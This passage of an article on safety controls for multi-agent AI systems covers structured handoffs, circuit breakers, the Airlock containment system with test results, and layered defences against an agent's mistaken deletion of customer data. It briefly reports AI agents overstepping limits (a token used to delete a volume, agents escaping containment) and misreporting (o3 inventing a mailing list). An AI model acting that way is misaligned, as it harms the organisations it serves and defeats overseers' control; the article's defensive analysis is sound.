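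If the chatbot passes on the request as ordinary text, the booking agent has to guess whatever is missing. It assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, as is usually the case, and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. A structured handoff uses a form with fields for the departure airport and cabin class. Both are empty, so the booking agent stops and has the chatbot ask the contractor.

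A form can't ensure that two agents interpret its fields the same way. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent orders coffee with the quantity "18" and the delivery date "03-07-2026". The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July. Both agents accept the form because it is complete. An agent could also fill an empty field with a guess, which would defeat the purpose of the form.

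Reid and colleagues therefore recommend also comparing the final result with the user's original request. This would show if the booking agent had left out the hotel or booked one night instead of two. It wouldn't show that the airport was wrong, because the contractor never mentioned one, so the two controls catch different mistakes.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker monitors a link for faults, such as requests that fail or take too long, and cuts the link after repeated faults. Engineers have long used circuit breakers between ordinary software services. *ContinuityBench* (2026) explains that they prevent cascading failures by temporarily halting requests to a service in trouble.

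*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes its three states, which take their names from electrical circuits:

- **Closed.** Requests pass normally while the breaker watches for faults.
- **Open.** Once it has confirmed a fault, the breaker blocks all requests for a set time.
- **Half-open.** When that time is up, the breaker lets one test request through. If the request succeeds, the breaker closes and the link works again. If it fails, the breaker opens for another period.

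A circuit breaker might open after five failures in a row and wait 60 seconds before testing the link. In the routing system, traffic then returns gradually, so a newly recovered tool doesn't get all the waiting requests at once.

The hard part of using a circuit breaker with agents is choosing what to count as a fault. A false claim usually arrives in a message that was delivered without error, so a breaker that counts only technical errors would not have counted o3's invented mailing list. It would have to count something like handoffs that fail a check or claims that contradict a trusted record. Passing a single test request is also weak evidence that an agent has recovered, because an agent that gets one handoff in five wrong will still pass 80% of the time.

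Breakers suit runaway activity better, because a program can easily measure it. Reid and colleagues suggest breakers that respond to the total use of a shared resource, first slowing the agents down and eventually pausing the whole system. Auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row works similarly, except that a person takes over instead of a timer.

### When other agents have already read the error

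Cutting a link between agents stops new messages, but agents that have already read a false message can still act on it. Zhan and colleagues built Airlock to handle this, and it records which agent read which output. When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock traces everything that depended on it and holds back the resulting actions. One version pauses all the affected work, and a more selective version blocks only what could lead to a harmful action.

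The researchers planted faults in groups of agents and compared Airlock with the built-in controls of two frameworks, Google's A2A and LangGraph. The last column shows the median share of healthy work at risk that survived without the agents having to redo it.

| Response to the alert | Runs with no faulty action afterwards | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent (A2A) | 12 of 42 | 94% |
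| Cancel all agents (A2A) | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint (LangGraph) | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Pause all affected work (Airlock) | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Block only harmful routes (Airlock) | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Stopping only the faulty agent usually failed because the agents reading its output kept working. Returning to a checkpoint stopped the error, but the agents then reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 actions on outside systems. If those actions had been payments, some people would have been paid twice. In matching runs, the gap between Airlock's two versions was small and could be due to chance. It reached 46 percentage points only when the error was spreading very quickly.

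These workflows used simple programs in place of language models, but the researchers also tested Airlock in a smart home whose agents ran on real models. A false calendar entry made the agents prepare meeting rooms for the wrong booking. After the alert, Airlock blocked every wrong command to the lamps and every wrong announcement. Unlike the simpler version, the selective version also let a separate assistant keep answering most users' questions.

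In the main tests, Airlock had the big advantage of an accurate alert that identified the faulty output. In practice, finding that output may be the hardest part. Airlock also can't undo actions taken before the alert, and it works only if every agent sends its messages and actions through Airlock's software.

### One delete command, layer by layer

Suppose an agent is fixing a login problem in a company's test system. It decides that deleting a storage volume will help, and mistakenly chooses the one that holds customers' bookings. Each control would affect the command differently:

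| Control | What it limits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions for this task | The agent can change only the test system, so the deletion fails | The task also needs access to live systems |
| Expiring credentials | An old token that the agent finds no longer works | The token is still current |
| New authorisation for each privileged step | The storage system refuses a deletion that the task doesn't include | The system checks only the operator's role |
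| Sandbox | The command never reaches the live storage | The sandbox has a connection to it |
| Rate limit | The agent can delete one volume but not the rest | One volume is enough to stop the business |
| Approval | A person or a model can refuse | The reviewer doesn't notice which volume it is |
| Delayed deletion | The bookings become unavailable but still exist | Nobody notices before the delay ends |
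| Separate backup | The company loses only bookings made since the last copy | The backup is old or doesn't work |
| Revocation and shutdown | The agent and its sub-agents can't delete anything else | A credential or a sub-agent escapes notice |

The first four controls can prevent the outage. Delayed deletion and backups only save the data, so customers can't see their bookings until someone restores the data. The company doesn't need to know in advance which control will work, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason.

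Three controls that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in 1,000 if their failures are independent. If all three depend on one administrator account that is misconfigured one time in ten, they fail together one time in ten. The agencies therefore warn against relying on a single security mechanism. Different controls can also cover each other's gaps. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) tested faulty messages between agents across 100 tasks and found that two protective mechanisms each corrected failures that the other missed.

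Shared weaknesses are easy to overlook. PocketOS had backups, but Railway's ordinary backups disappeared from view along with the volume. In auto mode, one Claude model checks another's actions, so both may misread a request in the same way. Airlock sends all its records to a central coordinator, which fell up to 91 seconds behind when Zhan and colleagues spread 63 agents over as many as 63 logical sites. In those tests, only 1 of 22 runs avoided faulty actions after the alert.

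### Only low-risk tasks?

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They recommend starting with clearly defined tasks and increasing an agent's independence in stages, with the option of reducing it after a failure. Until standards and tests improve, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and value reversibility above efficiency. For repetitive work, the agencies also suggest considering whether a simpler process would do, or whether the work is necessary.

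Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* argues for giving agents more autonomy because a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. With auto mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At the robotics company Nuro, agents do research overnight and people review the finished work in the morning. Anthropic sells this product, but the argument doesn't depend on its figures. If an agent can't reach live systems, and someone reviews its work before release, it seems reasonable to let it attempt something difficult.

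Technical controls needn't slow agents' work much, and they probably add far less delay than waiting for a person. Handoffs took 165 to 836 milliseconds under Airlock, compared with 7 to 50 under A2A, but total running times stayed within 8.5% of A2A's because the agents spent most of their time on the tasks themselves.

Judging risk by the task can miss dangers that come from access. Most companies would have called the PocketOS agent's job low-risk, but the danger came from the token. The agencies' warning about broad access would have helped more than their advice about tasks. A demanding job in a well-isolated environment can be safer than a trivial one on a machine that holds many credentials.

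But this argument holds only if the boundaries are where people think they are. The AWS engineer was wrong about what the role allowed, and OpenAI's agents found a way out of environments that were supposed to contain them. The agencies' restriction is a sensible default for an organisation that hasn't tested its boundaries. An organisation has a much better case for giving agents harder work once it has tried the forbidden commands itself, confirmed that the system blocks them and restored its data from a backup. Even then, a person should approve any action that can't be undone.
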